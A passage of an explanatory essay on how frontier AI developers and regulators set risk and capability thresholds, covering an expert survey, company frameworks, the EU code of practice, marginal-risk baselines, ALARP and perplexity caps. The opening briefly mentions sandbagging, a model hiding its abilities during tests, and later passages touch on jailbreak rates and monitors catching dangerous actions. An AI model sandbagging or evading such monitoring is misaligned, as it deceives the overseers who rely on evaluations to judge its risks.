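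This approach has two limits. First, a model might hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Second, as models improve, fewer will fail the hard tests. Once a model passes them, the company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, which requires a view of how much risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum's members use two kinds of threshold in sequence. The first identifies a dangerous capability, and the second determines whether the company may release the model with safeguards in place. The method is weakest at the second threshold. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), company frameworks lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it.

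Experts have doubts about both approaches. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
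| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
| A model that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed | 0.00 |

The experts were about as worried about capability tests as about risk estimates, which weakens the claim that capability thresholds are the measurable option. They wanted risk estimates to influence decisions but were divided or neutral on whether a high estimate should block a release. The survey is modest evidence, since fewer than half of those invited took part and the questions may have been worded as if thresholds were desirable.

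### What companies commit to

SaferAI's assessment found that no company stated its risk tolerance in terms of both probability and severity. Some gave only the severity. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

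xAI's definition covers much smaller disasters, but that doesn't make its policy stricter. A company that tolerated a 1 in 10 yearly chance of 100 deaths would accept ten expected deaths a year. One that tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths would accept half a death.

Companies could instead set numerical limits on test results, but these are also hard to connect to harm. SaferAI's example of a measurable limit is that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) should succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success and about 300 for a 95% chance. The harm would depend on what the model revealed, how many people tried and how many could use the answer. A 10% limit might be safe if the model revealed only textbook chemistry, but even 0.01% might be too high if it revealed the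 one missing step in making a weapon.

OpenAI has one numerical capability threshold, for AI that speeds up its own development. A model reaches it if it helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company can measure this, but OpenAI's framework doesn't link the threshold to a probability of harm.

SaferAI scored the companies against criteria that some of its own staff had helped to develop, so the low marks partly reflect its view of what a framework should contain. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests that companies with weak governance have failed to adopt known methods, but that some of the methods needed for risk analysis don't exist yet.

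Frameworks also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some commitments include deleting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), while others involve only a pause in development. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies usually judge each kind of risk separately and rarely explain how to judge the total risk. A model could therefore be just within the limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control without anyone having decided whether the combined risk was acceptable.

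Laws may discourage companies from making more precise commitments. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, and it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep jailbreaks below 1% than a promise to maintain "appropriate" safeguards.

### The EU code of practice

Developers of the most capable models can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories have to decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and may also use risk estimates. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

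The code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a company believes a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If better tools could add ten points after release and the company's tests might miss another five, the company should act at 45%. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out such margins.

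Under the code, developers can describe risk in words such as "moderate", place it in a matrix as unlikely but high-impact, or give ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros. This makes the code compatible with both sides of the argument and therefore easier to adopt. But it also makes companies harder to compare, because one developer could call a risk "moderate" while another puts the same risk at 5%.

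The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company now has to defend its judgement of acceptable risk to the Commission, which has no common figure to compare that judgement with.

EU law also limits how much testing the regulator can demand, because the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Mougan and colleagues conclude that weighing the two takes a normative judgement as well as science. Regulators therefore still have to make value judgements if they choose capability tests instead of risk targets.

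### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the AI counterpart of GAMAB, since both compare a new system with what people already have. But GAMAB normally allows no overall increase in risk, whereas companies that use marginal risk usually ask whether the increase is small. Another difference is that a new metro line replaces the old one, while a new AI model may be available alongside older ones.

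The baseline varies from company to company. The Frontier Model Forum described its members' approaches in June 2025:

| Company | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline before safeguards; may reconsider safeguards if a rival lacks them |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones |
| Google | May adjust security if similar models are widely available and haven't demonstrably contributed to severe harm |
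| Meta | Outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, can't already produce |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |

Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense because, if anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power station, a company that withholds a similar one loses customers without protecting anyone. The forum adds that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while less careful ones go ahead. A fixed baseline also ignores changes unrelated to AI, such as a fall in the price of laboratory equipment.

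But every company can make the same argument. Suppose two companies each have a new model, and the yearly chance of a major attack is 1 in 1,000 if neither model is released and 5 in 1,000 if at least one is. Each company expects the other to release its model, so each calculates that its own release will add no risk. Both release their models, and the risk rises by 4 in 1,000, but neither company includes any of that increase in its assessment.

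Companies have set conditions to limit this. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than its rival, and confirm that weaker safeguards don't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic similarly promised to stay more cautious than the other developer and to push for regulation. These conditions help, but staying safer than a very careless rival is not a demanding standard. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is stronger, although checking it would require the kind of risk estimate that critics consider unreliable.

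Moving baselines also let risk build up gradually. Suppose a company accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk of the previous one, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 10 in 10,000.

| Release | Yearly risk per 10,000 | Increase over previous release | Increase over original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12.1 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 13.3 | 10% | 33% |
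| 4 | 14.6 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 16.1 | 10% | 61% |

All five releases pass, yet together they raise the risk by 61%. With a fixed baseline and the same 10% allowance, only the first would pass. At one release a month, the risk would be about ten times its original level after two years. The forum calls this "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Railway regulators guard against a poor baseline by requiring that the old system would still qualify for approval today. A similar rule for AI would prevent companies from using a reckless competitor's model as the baseline. Someone would then have to decide which models are acceptable in absolute terms, so marginal risk can supplement a limit on total risk but can't replace it.

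### ALARP and potentially unlimited harm

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose using ALARP in safety cases (structured safety arguments) for frontier AI. They criticise existing ones for relying too much on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests.

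If a model might help someone make a chemical weapon, its developer would first remove dangerous facts from the training data. The developer can't catch them all in so much data, so it would also train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further protections for the remaining cases. It would document each step and state who accepted the remaining risk. Because this approach doesn't require a probability of catastrophe, it appeals to people who distrust such figures.

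The proposal is hard to apply to extinction. Feakins and colleagues write that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing it, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because it lets a developer accept a remaining risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

But ALARP can't do this if the harm is infinite. Any reduction in its probability then has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every measure that might help.

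With a finite value, the test works but is extremely demanding. At HSE's £2,264,000 per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of about £18,000 trillion, excluding future generations. A disproportion factor of 10 would then make a £5 million safeguard compulsory if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 36 billion. No developer could show that a plausible safeguard achieves less than that, so developers would rarely have grounds to leave one out.

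The same arithmetic could rule out releasing the model. If withholding it counted as a safety measure and cost £40 billion in lost benefits, the developer would have to withhold it whenever release added more than about 1 in 4.5 million to the chance of extinction. To justify a release, the developer would therefore need the kind of probability estimate that ALARP seemed to make unnecessary.

ALARP is more useful for harms of limited scale, such as fraud or most cyberattacks, and for making developers explain why they haven't adopted an available safeguard. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues gave the principle an average rating of 0.90, but the version they rated applies to risks between a broadly acceptable level and an unacceptable one, as HSE's does. Feakins and colleagues leave it to regulators, developers, users and others affected to decide what level of risk is tolerable,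 so their proposal still needs an upper limit from somewhere else.

### Limiting capability by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed comparing models by perplexity, which is even less informative about harm but much easier to calculate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models on this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards.

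Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word, or part of a word, a probability p, then over a long text

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8, or if it alternates between 1 in 2 and 1 in 32. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is an exponential of the loss, which developers already track during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

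On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would agree on a series of limits, and each would promise not to pass the next one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as confidence in safety grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

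A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it doesn't let a company build a stronger model after finding a way to train equally good models with half the computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who makes a similar point but is unsure that perplexity is the right measure.

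Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become more capable in that stage without getting closer to the limit.

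Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap from open-weight models. At a fixed perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 20 points in a year, models at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 10. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, but doubts that the estimate would hold if a cap led companies to put all their effort into later training.

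A fixed perplexity limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models, much as a moving baseline allows increasing risk. Regulators could tighten the limit each year or combine it with tests of finished models. They would also need to decide how good a company's monitoring must be before the company may pass the next limit. Whether catching 99% of dangerous actions is enough depends on how many the model attempts and how much harm the other 1% would do.
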